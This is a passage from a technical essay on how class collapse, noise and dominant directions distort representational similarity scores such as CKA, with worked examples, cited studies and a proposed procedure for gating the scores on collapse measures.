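| 1% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
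| 10% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Even when half the variance lies within classes and is completely unrelated between the networks, CKA is 0.86. The class means spread their half of the variance over only nine directions, so each of their components is much larger than the within-class components. Subtracting the class means lowers CKA to its permutation baseline of 50/990, or about 0.05.

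Even when both networks' activations cluster tightly by class, their CKA is 1 only if their class means are also arranged in the same way. If the arrangements differed, the score would fall, and it would measure how similar the relations between classes are in the two networks.

Results from trained networks fit this account. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) trained image classifiers with and without a small change to the training method that barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, differences between classes made up about 85% of the variance, and debiased CKA between the two versions was 0.95. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, differences between classes made up 56% of the variance, and CKA was 0.77. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

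### Structure inside a collapsed class

The small differences inside a collapsed class can still carry information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on only the five labels. The activations collapsed into five groups, and the group means formed the symmetrical arrangement.

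Yang and colleagues then looked for two clusters inside each group, without using the original labels. They trained a linear classifier on the activations using the ten clusters as labels. After they matched clusters to classes, the classifier identified the ten original classes with more than 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

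Yang and colleagues found the clusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. The clusters were less distinct when the merged classes were similar. In a network trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, but both were separate from buses and trains.

Neighbour stability could reveal such clusters where CKA would not. With 1,000 test images, each of the five groups contains 200. If two networks arranged the images inside each group at random, neighbour stability would be about 0.05 (10/199). If both networks separated the two original classes but arranged the images within each class at random, it would be about 0.10 (10/99). CKA would be close to 1 in both cases, because the gap between two clusters in a group is small compared with the gaps between groups.

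Computing CKA on a single class removes the differences between classes, because centring subtracts that class's mean. *POUR* compares a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 with another trained on all but one class. CKA was 0.98 on the nine shared classes and 0.26 on the omitted class. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding scores were 0.78 and 0.60.

*POUR* treats low similarity on the omitted class as a sign of forgetting. But two networks that have both learned a class may also score low on that class alone if they arrange its members differently. Computing CKA on a single shared class would provide the missing comparison. There is some evidence for the paper's interpretation, though, because fine-tuning the original network on the nine other classes raised its CKA with the second network on the omitted class from 0.26 to 0.63.

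*Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 competition on comparing representations, applies the same idea to many vision models. It argues that when the test images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether the models can do the same task. The lowest-capacity models aligned most closely, which the paper attributes to a lack of room for anything beyond the categories. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed differences between architectures.

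Breeds are also categories, so a network trained to tell them apart could collapse them too. To remove the effect of labels altogether, a researcher would have to compare images within one breed or subtract each breed's mean.

### Relations between labels

Collapse can also erase how classes relate to one another. In the symmetrical arrangement, cats are as far from dogs as they are from trucks. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines how this fits with language models, which do represent similarities of meaning. A long text almost never appears twice in training with different next words, so the theory of class collapse predicts that texts with different next words will end up equally far apart.

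Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input contained a shade of a colour, a variant of a shape and a unique identifier. The correct answer was the combination of colour and shape, such as "red circle", which gave eight labels for 800 inputs. They compared the Gram matrix of the activations with two templates. In the semantic template, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (2, 1 or 0). In the label-only template, it depends only on whether their labels match.

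The models matched the semantic template best early in training, at around 30 passes through the data, and some matched it almost perfectly. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards the label-only template, and the largest models had moved furthest. The overall pattern was the same in the other two languages, which had simple grammars, but in the third language faint traces of the semantic structure remained at the end, especially in narrow models.

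CKA between the two templates shows how much of this change the score would register. After centring, the semantic template has one component for colour, with an eigenvalue of 4, and three for shape, with eigenvalues of 2, up to a common factor. The label-only template has seven components with eigenvalues of 1, and these span the other four. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{4+2+2+2}{\sqrt{4^2+3\times2^2}\,\sqrt{7}}=\frac{10}{14}\approx0.71.$$

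A model that moved completely from one template to the other would score 0.71 with its earlier self, although it would no longer represent which labels share a colour or shape. Two models that had both made this change would score 1 with each other. Neighbour stability with 10 neighbours would not detect the loss either, because each input has 99 others with the same label, and its 10 nearest neighbours are among them both before and after the change. The score would include relations between labels only with more than 99 neighbours per input.

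Zhao and colleagues suggest that the semantic structure seen in image classifiers may be temporary too. Their experiments do not contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who studied differences among inputs with the same label rather than relations between labels. Zhao and colleagues trained their models for thousands of passes over small datasets, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. It is therefore unclear how close large language models come to this kind of collapse.

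### Deleting the small components

CKA can miss important changes even in layers without class collapse, because it gives so little weight to small principal components. Suppose we keep only the *k* largest components of a representation *X* and call the result $X_k$. The components that remain are identical in the two versions, so the eigenvalue form of CKA reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_k)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}} .$$

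For example, if a layer has 768 components with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, deleting all but the ten largest removes 59% of the variance but lowers CKA only to 0.97.

Deleting the largest component, by contrast, lowers CKA sharply. When Raju removed it from synthetic data whose eigenvalues fell as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, CKA with the original dropped to 0.27. The corresponding formula, whose numerator omits only the first eigenvalue, gives 0.28.

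Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), measured the consequences in the language model BERT. They argued that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to others. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a simple classifier on the rest to identify positive sentences in film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the change it caused exceeded the average difference between networks trained from different random starting weights.

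The table compares CKA with Procrustes distance and with a version of CCA that gives more weight to important directions. Accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance level was 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Deleting 97% of BERT's 768 components leaves about 23. Elsewhere in the paper, Ding and colleagues make the stronger claim that CKA fails to detect changes outside the top 10 components. The percentages depend on the threshold as well as the measure, because a change must be larger to exceed the threshold when the measure varies a lot between random starts.

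The low weight on small components also has a benefit. When Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models trained from different starting weights, layer 7 of one was closer under CKA to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Under weighted CCA, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own network. CKA was less sensitive to random differences between training runs, but also less sensitive to the loss of useful information. Procrustes distance was a compromise between the two and performed consistently well in their wider tests.

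### Agreement between halves of the features

A different way to test whether a geometry is stable is to look for the same arrangement in different parts of one representation. Raju's measure, split-half stability, works as follows:

1. Divide the features at random into two halves.
2. In each half, compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.
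4. Repeat for 30 random divisions and average the results.

A value near 1 means that the pairs of inputs have nearly the same distance ranking in both halves, and a value near 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

Raju built pairs of synthetic representations to show that this stability and CKA can vary separately:

| Pair of representations | Split-half stability | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
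| Same strong signal, small added noise | 0.701 | 0.998 |
| Two unrelated strong signals | 0.701 | 0.001 |
| Two mostly random representations, unrelated | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Random noise and a slightly altered copy of it | −0.001 | 0.978 |

The last pair is the most relevant to collapse. The first representation was a matrix of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, covering 200 inputs and 256 features. The second was the same matrix with new noise added, at a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected score is 1/(1 + 0.15²), or 0.978, which matches the measured value. Yet the distances in one half of the features cannot be used to predict the distances in the other half. Debiasing does not fix this problem, because the two matrices share almost all their noise.

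The same could happen with neighbouring layers in a single run of a collapsed network. These layers share some of their noise, so CKA between them may be high even though a second run would arrange the inputs differently.

However, split-half stability depends on the choice of axes. Raju took a representation with a stability of 0.903 and rotated it so that each feature became one principal component. Stability fell almost to 0, although the rotation left every distance between inputs unchanged and CKA with the original was 1.000. The two halves of the features then contained different components, so they no longer agreed. Low stability therefore does not show that the distances computed from all the features are unreliable.

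Raju considers this dependence intentional, because researchers sometimes analyse only some of a layer's neurons and need to know whether the choice matters. Even for this purpose, the evidence is mixed. Across 170 vision models, Raju trained linear classifiers on random halves of the features and measured how much their accuracy varied. After adjusting for how well each model suited the task, higher stability was associated with less variation on five of six datasets. However, the DINOv2 models had the lowest average stability of 36 model families on CIFAR-10, even though their classifiers were among the most consistent.

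High stability does not rule out collapse either. In the same 170 models, stability tended to be higher when the top component explained more of the variance (average rank correlation 0.39) and lower when the participation ratio was high. A dominant direction that involves many features appears in both halves, so it can make them agree. Split-half stability can therefore detect a layer of independent noise, but it may also be high for a layer that varies along only one direction.

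### Evidence that CKA tracks function

A collapsed geometry suits some tasks. A classifier only has to assign each image to the right class, and a fully collapsed network does this by choosing the nearest class mean. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to deliberately misleading images improved while collapse progressed. *POUR* proves that, if the classes are equally common and each forms a round Gaussian cloud around its mean, the symmetrical arrangement gives the best possible classifier as the clouds shrink.

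A CKA of 1 correctly indicates that two such networks separate the same classes, which is useful to know. It misleads when a researcher also treats it as evidence about individual images, for example to predict whether the networks would retrieve the same pictures as similar to a given image. The result may also differ between training and test images. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found class collapse only on training data and another that found it on test images and even on new classes.

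CKA has also done well in comparisons with behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compares eight measures on vision models, using the criterion that differences in behaviour should correspond to differences in representation. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance were particularly good at separating trained networks from untrained ones. The difference between trained and untrained networks is much larger than the loss of fine structure inside a class, so this result is compatible with CKA's failures on smaller changes.

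A stronger test comes from models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes and camera positions from ordinary images. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) removed every possible run of consecutive layers from the main part of three such models, producing 3,018 versions. They measured the damage with seven kinds of error in the camera positions and reconstructed scenes, then tested whether CKA between the activations entering and leaving a run of layers could predict the damage from removing it.

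In the model VGGT-Ω, the correlation between predicted and measured damage was around 0.9. Cosine similarity and CCA had slightly higher correlations than CKA, but CKA's predictions were closest to the measured values, with an average error of 0.12 compared with about 0.25 for the other two. These errors are on a scale where 1 is the largest damage from removing any single run.

CKA was also useful for choosing which layers to remove. Zhang and colleagues compressed the three models by removing 18 of 48 layers, 16 of 36 and 10 of 48. In all three cases, using CKA led to exactly the same choice of layers as measuring the damage directly, with an estimated compute time of less than one GPU-hour instead of about 33. After a simple linear correction for the missing layers, the average error in VGGT-Ω's camera positions rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres.

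This success contrasts with the pruned language models that kept a high CKA but answered questions at chance level. High CKA does not guarantee that layers can be removed safely. A run of layers that only rotated the activations would have a CKA of 1, but removing it could leave the next layer with inputs it cannot use. In the models where CKA worked, the layers with high CKA evidently made few changes that later layers relied on. For the original VGGT model, however, CKA was a worse guide to which layers to remove than the direct measurements when more than 16 were removed.

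## Gating similarity scores on a collapse measure

High CKA was a good guide to which layers could be removed from VGGT-Ω but a poor one for some pruned language models, and researchers could not distinguish the two cases from the score alone. They can at least guard against the errors that collapse causes by using gates, which are rules, fixed in advance, that withhold or flag a similarity score when a collapse measure crosses a threshold. Researchers need several gates because noise, far inputs and dominant directions each distort the scores differently.

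### The procedure in order

```
FIX IN ADVANCE: the two layers, the inputs, k, all thresholds,
                how many inputs to drop, 200 shuffles

for each layer:
    run the network twice on the same inputs, with independent noise
    convert the activations to double precision
    subtract each feature's mean within each pass
    T      = mean squared row length in pass 1
    N      = half the mean squared distance between matching rows
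             of passes 1 and 2
    top    = largest squared eigenvalue / sum of squared eigenvalues
    single = largest share of the squared Gram norm from one input
    self   = each score between pass 1 and pass 2

for each score (debiased CKA, neighbour stability):
    if T/N is below this score's threshold in either layer:
        report "not interpretable: too close to the noise floor"
        go to the next score
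    s      = score(first layer in pass 1, second layer in pass 2)
    chance = the same score after each of 200 shuffles of the
             second layer's rows
    s_drop = s without the most influential inputs, centred again
    s_rest = s without each layer's first component
    if the score is CKA, and top or single is above its threshold
    in either layer:
        report "not interpretable: one direction or input dominates"
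    else if s is not above 95% of the chance scores:
        report "not distinguishable from chance"
    else:
        report s
    print chance, s_drop and s_rest

print T, N, top, single, self, participation ratio and
effective rank for both layers, whatever the verdict
```

*SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a method for preventing collapse in joint-embedding models, is a partial precedent for centring in high precision. It centres the activations and computes covariances in 32-bit precision, with automatic switching to lower precision turned off. Double precision is a further precaution against the cancellation errors that arise when activations are tightly clustered far from the origin.

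Repeated passes over the same inputs give the noise floor. Neuroscientists routinely show an animal the same stimulus several times, and Xiong and colleagues prove that two trials per stimulus are enough for an unbiased estimate of centred kernel distance, even when the noise is correlated across neurons. Using the passes to decide whether to report a score at all is a separate step, justified because fixed noise makes up a growing share of the measured variation as activations collapse.

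*N* misses any rounding error that the two passes share, so the passes must be run in ways that make their rounding errors differ. Changing the batch size or numerical precision between passes exposes some of the error they would otherwise share. If one pass is far more precise than the other, almost all the difference comes from the less precise one, so the factor of one half in *N* should be dropped.

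The procedure takes the two layers it compares from separate passes, so that layers of the same network cannot score highly just because they share noise.

### Measuring concentration in squares

A far input can dominate CKA while its share of the variance is small. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, a shared far input at 10 radii raised CKA to 0.55 but accounted for only 9% of the variance. The participation ratio was still 60 and the effective rank about 89, compared with 100 for both before the input was moved. A gate set at half the healthy value of either measure would therefore have accepted the score.

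A better measure is the share of the squared Gram norm that lies in one input's row and column. If *K* is the centred Gram matrix, input *i* accounts for

$$h_i=\frac{2\sum_j K_{ij}^2-K_{ii}^2}{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}.$$

This is about 0.2% for an ordinary input in the example and about 50% for the input at 10 radii. The first component's share of the squared eigenvalues is also 50%, which is why the pseudocode squares the eigenvalues before taking the share.

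The single-input measure follows from the formula for CKA. Delisle and Tan had already used the top component's share to quantify the same weakness, which they found in the usual score for sparse autoencoders. If the first component carries a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the error in everything else is $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error. This prediction was within 0.2% of the measured factor in the models they tested.

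These gates withhold only CKA scores. With Euclidean distance, one distant input hardly affects the other inputs' neighbours, so it is no reason to discard neighbour stability. A direction that separates many inputs can still determine the neighbours, and repeating the measurement without the first component tests for this.

### Baselines and repeats

The permutation step follows Gröger and colleagues, who use 200 shuffles and compute

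$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{201}.$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The paper's "gating rule" accepts only scores above the 95% threshold. The paper proves that this rule accepts unrelated representations at most 5% of the time, provided that all shuffles are equally plausible. Testing hundreds of layer pairs requires a further correction for the number of tests, which the paper also applies.

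Choosing the layers in advance avoids having to calibrate a maximum over layer pairs. Shi and colleagues found that this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size in the LLaMA-1 family from 0.68 to −0.85.

Both repeats have precedents. In image networks, dropping the most extreme images made the bright blocks in CKA heatmaps disappear. Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training their autoencoders and added it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in a second training run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, which shows that the first component had been obscuring reproducible structure.

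One repeat cannot replace the other, because dropping a few inputs may leave the dominant direction in place, as dropping the first token did in Qwen-2.5-7B. A researcher should drop the same inputs from both layers, then centre again because the mean has changed. The results apply to narrower questions than the original score did, so the researcher should report them alongside the verdict rather than in place of it.

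A score that is "not distinguishable from chance" also differs from one that is "not interpretable", because the measurement worked and found no similarity above the baseline. Keshari makes a similar distinction for game-playing agents by comparing their returns with those of an agent that acts at random on the same levels. An agent's returns can be above the random agent's, below them, equivalent to them or not distinguishable from them. "Equivalent" requires a separate test with a margin set beforehand, so failing to find a difference does not count as evidence that there is none.

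Printing the collapse measures lets readers see why a similarity score passed or failed the gate. The centred kernel distance and the norms of the two Gram matrices are also worth printing.

### Failures and the checks that catch them

The table shows how the checks handle the main failures of plain CKA.

| Failure | Spread over noise | Effective rank | Single-input share | Permutation test | Repeats |
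|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in both layers | catches | misses | misses | catches | miss |
| Noise that two layers share within one pass | catches | misses | misses | misses | miss |
| One far input in both layers | misses | catches if far enough | catches | misses | catch |
| One far input in only one layer | misses | catches if far enough | catches | misses | catch |
| A dominant direction across many inputs | misses | catches | misses | misses | catch |
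| Class collapse | misses | misses | misses | misses | miss |

The permutation test and effective rank each detect a problem that the other misses. Independent noise fails the permutation test because its permutation baseline is as high as its CKA, but its effective rank is close to the maximum. The shared input at 30 radii easily passes the permutation test, but its effective rank falls from 100 to about 23.

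No gate in the table detects class collapse. Shuffling within classes or subtracting the class means can reveal it, but only if the researcher knows which groups matter.

Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, compared two networks that predict energies and forces for arrangements of atoms. Subtracting the mean vector of each chemical element reduced CKA between the networks' earliest layers from 0.862 to 0.004. Both networks receive the atomic number as an input, and their early layers had little else in common.

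### A worked case from atomic models

Stepurko and Laulainen's study, from November 2026, is also a precedent for checking the health of representations before interpreting them. They passed 154,875 crystals through the two networks and tested which properties of a material they could predict from each layer. A collapsed layer would have lowered every prediction score, so they first computed several measures for every layer:

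- the mean cosine between activation vectors
- the condition number, which is the largest covariance eigenvalue divided by the smallest that exceeds a millionth of the largest (smaller ones they treat as rounding error)
- the number of principal components that together hold 90% of the variance
- CKA and the overlap of neighbour sets between adjacent layers

The fourth message-passing layer of the network ORB-v3 looked suspicious because its mean cosine was 0.392, compared with 0.165 in the third layer and 0.061 in the fifth. A gate on cosine alone might have flagged the fourth layer as collapsed.

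The mean vector's length and the spread explain the rise in mean cosine. If all vectors have about the same length, the mean cosine should be close to m² / (m² + s²), where m is the length of the mean vector and s is the spread.

| Layer | Length of the mean | Spread | Cosine expected from the offset | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 3.2 | 7.2 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 7.5 | 0.390 | 0.392 |
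| Fifth | 1.9 | 7.5 | 0.060 | 0.061 |

The offset accounts almost exactly for the cosine, while the spread hardly changes. Stepurko and Laulainen likewise concluded that the vectors had moved away from the origin together without becoming less diverse. It also still took 120 components to explain 90% of the variance in the fourth layer, whose CKA with an adjacent layer was 0.999.

The first step in applying the procedure to that 0.999 is to check the noise. The study did not estimate *N* from repeated passes, but a rough calculation is possible. The vectors have a typical length of about 9.6. If rounding moved them by 1.3% of their length between passes, the largest typical movement that Khatri measured in language models running in bfloat16, *N* would be about 0.008 and *T* about 56. That is a ratio of roughly 7,000, so the layer would pass any reasonable noise gate.

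The concentration gates are harder to settle. A layer can need 120 components to reach 90% of the variance and still have one dominant direction. Suppose one direction in a 256-feature layer held 81% of the variance and the other 255 shared the rest equally. Reaching 90% would still take about 120 components, but CKA would depend almost entirely on the first one.

The layer has not collapsed to a point, so the cosine gave a false alarm. The CKA of 0.999 is provisional until someone computes the first component's share and the largest single-input share. If both are small, the score can be used as a measure of overall geometry. This uncertainty does not undermine the study's use of the checks, because its main results rest on the performance of trained predictors, not on this CKA score.

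### Half the healthy rank and a paired reference

Sun and colleagues, also in November 2026, studied models that learn to predict the results of a robot's actions. They used two rules to identify runs with low effective rank. In an exploratory audit of 37 training runs, they flagged the 13 whose effective rank was less than half that of a healthy run at the same epoch.

In a later, formal audit, Sun and colleagues paired a run from each of ten random seeds with a reference that had the same seed and amount of training but a different implementation of attention in its encoder. For each run and reference, they divided the effective rank of each of two layers by its maximum possible value and took the lower result. They then resampled the test sequences 10,000 times and computed the logarithm of the ratio of the run's result to the reference's. They recorded a drop if the upper end of a one-sided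 95% confidence interval for this logarithm was below zero.

| Training condition | Runs with a drop in rank |
|---|---|
| No penalty against collapse | 10 of 10 |
| SIGReg penalty | 5 of 10 |
| SIGReg with the SADL penalty | 0 of 10 |

Pairing improves on a fixed cut-off because it removes differences due to the seed or the stage of training. But unlike the exploratory rule, which tests whether the drop is large, the bootstrap tests only whether it is larger than sampling error. With enough test sequences, a reliable drop of 1% would count as an event under the bootstrap. Stepurko and Laulainen faced the same problem with about 31,000 test materials and graded every difference by size as well as significance. A gate could likewise require a drop that is both large and statistically clear.

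A paired test also depends on the reference run being healthy. In the ten reference runs, differences between inputs made up only 9% to 22% of the squared length of the encoder's vectors by the end of training, and the shared mean made up the rest. Sun and colleagues classify such runs as "degraded", so a run without a recorded drop was not necessarily healthy.

Sun and colleagues' results show how effective rank can mislead when activations collapse. Their runs without a penalty had collapsed so far that differences between inputs typically made up less than a millionth of the activations' squared length. Yet the median effective rank of these runs was 69.4, compared with 52.7 for the healthy runs trained with SADL. Sun and colleagues warn that the higher number reflects numerical noise.

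In the paired audit, the same ten runs have a normalised effective rank of 0.005, or about one dimension out of 192. The two calculations probably treat near-zero covariance differently, so a gate on effective rank could pass or reject the same collapsed layer depending on which code computes the rank.

The mean cosine in these runs was 1.000, so a cosine check would have caught them. Dinh and Vo track effective rank and cosine together because the two measures respond to different changes. But a cosine gate strict enough to be useful may raise false alarms like the one in ORB-v3. Comparing the spread with the noise floor avoids both missed collapses and false alarms.

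### Thresholds have to be calibrated

No published cut-off works for every network. Sun and colleagues call a run collapsed if differences between inputs make up less than 5% of the squared length of its vectors, and degraded if they make up between 5% and 50%. In the last layer of UMA-S, the second network in the materials study, the mean vector was 1.47 times as long as the typical distance from the mean. That gives a share of about 32%, which would make the layer "degraded", although Stepurko and Laulainen found it healthy by their measures. One of Sun and colleagues' own runs had a share of only 5.3% and still completed 92% of its tasks.

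Effective rank has a similar problem, because its highest possible value depends on the number of images and features. For this reason, *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) mainly compares each model's effective rank with that model's own baseline. It reports effective rank alongside CKA between clean and corrupted scans.

Even within one network, a fixed threshold can fail at certain stages of training. *Force without transmission* (2026) defines collapse as a stable rank below 1.5 in the last block. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so for centred activations, a value below 1.5 means that one direction carries more than two-thirds of the variance. In 24 of 26 healthy control runs, stable rank fell below this threshold during the first 160 training steps, and all of these runs had recovered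 by step 550.

A gate should withhold CKA during such a dip because one direction dominates the score at that point, but the dip alone doesn't show that training has failed. Diagnosing lasting collapse takes several measurements over time, since two of the ten collapses in the main experiments lasted only one to three measurements and then recovered without intervention.

The most direct way to set a noise threshold is to make a healthy layer fail on purpose. The noise has to stay at its original size while the activations shrink. This method follows from the derivations and has five steps:

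1. Average each input's activations over many passes of a healthy checkpoint to obtain a nearly noise-free cloud.
2. Shrink the cloud towards its mean by a chosen factor, leaving the mean where it is.
3. Make two copies and add to each the full-sized noise recorded in a different pass. If the network runs in a 16-bit format, round the copies to that format.
4. Compute *T*/*N* and the similarity scores between the copies.
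5. Repeat with smaller and smaller clouds, and set the threshold where a score falls below a tolerance chosen beforehand, such as 0.95.

The table gives estimated results for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 features. The signal varies equally along five directions, the noise varies equally in every direction, and the signal's spread starts at 100 times that of the noise. The neighbour figures use *k* = 10 and come from the rough formula for lost neighbours, which no longer applies in the last two rows.

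| Cloud shrunk by a factor of | *T*/*N* | Debiased CKA between copies | Neighbours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 101 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.00 | about a quarter |
| 300 | 1.1 | 0.89 | most |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.07 | nearly all |

A *T*/*N* threshold of 2 would be adequate for CKA here, but neighbour stability needs a much higher one, so the procedure sets a separate threshold for each score. The thresholds also depend on the signal. If it varied equally along 100 directions instead of five, debiased CKA would be 0.93 at a *T*/*N* of 2 and 0.29 at 1.1.

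The same approach works for the concentration gates. The researcher takes a healthy layer and a second layer with shuffled rows, moves the input at the same row number outwards in both, and watches for CKA to rise. In the earlier example, the single-input share was already about 6% at 5 radii, where CKA had only begun to rise, so a 5% threshold would have caught the problem before it became serious.

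A real collapse may remove small but useful directions first, which the uniform shrinkage used in calibration does not reproduce. A researcher who suspects this pattern can shrink only the smaller components in the calibration test.

### Gating removes the checkpoints that changed most

Discarding scores creates a selection problem. Suppose a study compares ten checkpoints with the starting network. Seven pass the gates with an average debiased CKA of 0.90, and three fail because their activations have collapsed. The average covers only the seven checkpoints that had not collapsed, so reporting it alone would make it seem that the network hardly changed.

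The three missing scores could in principle lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the average over all ten is between 0.33 and 0.93. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting only the seven-score average of 0.90, because its width shows how little the seven scores constrain the average of all ten.

Comparisons between training methods can go wrong in the same way. Gating Sun and colleagues' runs on a drop in rank would keep five of the ten SIGReg runs and all ten SADL runs. Averaging the remaining runs would then compare the better half of the SIGReg runs with all of the SADL runs. The results should therefore begin with the share of runs in each group that fail the gate. Researchers can then compare scores for the seeds or layers that passed in every group, if they state that the comparison covers only those.

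Without gating, the average similarity score is still biased because it includes collapsed layers, whose scores may be close to 1 or 0 for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Measures that remain meaningful after collapse, such as the spread-to-noise ratio or the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations, can be used at every checkpoint.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the scores

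Gates give researchers more choices, and those choices can hide unwelcome results. A researcher who expects two networks to be similar could raise the noise threshold until the dissimilar layers drop out, while one who expects a difference could lower the single-input threshold until the high scores disappear. Even a justified correction can reverse a trend, as the LLaMA-1 example shows.

Fixing the thresholds on separate data before computing the main scores is the best protection. When that is no longer possible, researchers can still disclose the order of events. Keshari wrote an analysis plan after seeing initial results, then evaluated the same trained agents on additional sets of game levels. Keshari calls this a pre-specified re-analysis and explains why it is not a pre-registration. Shi and colleagues label their tests as preregistered or exploratory, and *Force without transmission*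 marks the analyses added after the main runs.

Keshari's study also shows that a cut-off without a reference can mislead. Keshari tested whether the entropy (randomness) of an agent's actions could identify agents that had failed to learn. Keshari set cut-offs of 2.0 and 2.3, which flagged six of eight games. But agents scored clearly above the random floor on new levels in five of the eight, including miner, a flagged game where they scored 5.1 times the floor.

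Readers can check how much a gate affects the verdicts if the paper reports the threshold at which each verdict would change. For example, "this score passes for any noise threshold below 40" is more informative than "this score passed". If a conclusion holds only for thresholds between 8 and 9, the paper should present it as exploratory.

### A collapsed layer is still a result

"Not interpretable" describes the similarity score, not the layer. The fact that a layer's spread has fallen to the noise floor is often the most important thing a study can report about that layer, and *T*/*N* shows it more directly than any CKA value could. The procedure therefore prints the measures whatever the verdict, so that this result is reported even when the score is withheld.

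Effective rank may even drop before performance does. After one epoch, Sun and colleagues' runs with SIGReg completed 31.9% of their tasks on average and the paired reference runs 32.0%, although effective rank had already dropped in half of the SIGReg runs. After the second epoch, the SIGReg runs averaged 40.0% and the reference runs 48.9%. Ten seeds are too few to show that the drop in rank caused the difference, but researchers who recorded only task success would have missed the early drop.

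If averaging over more passes or running the network at higher precision recovers differences between the inputs, the researcher can recompute the similarity scores on the cleaner activations and apply the same gates.
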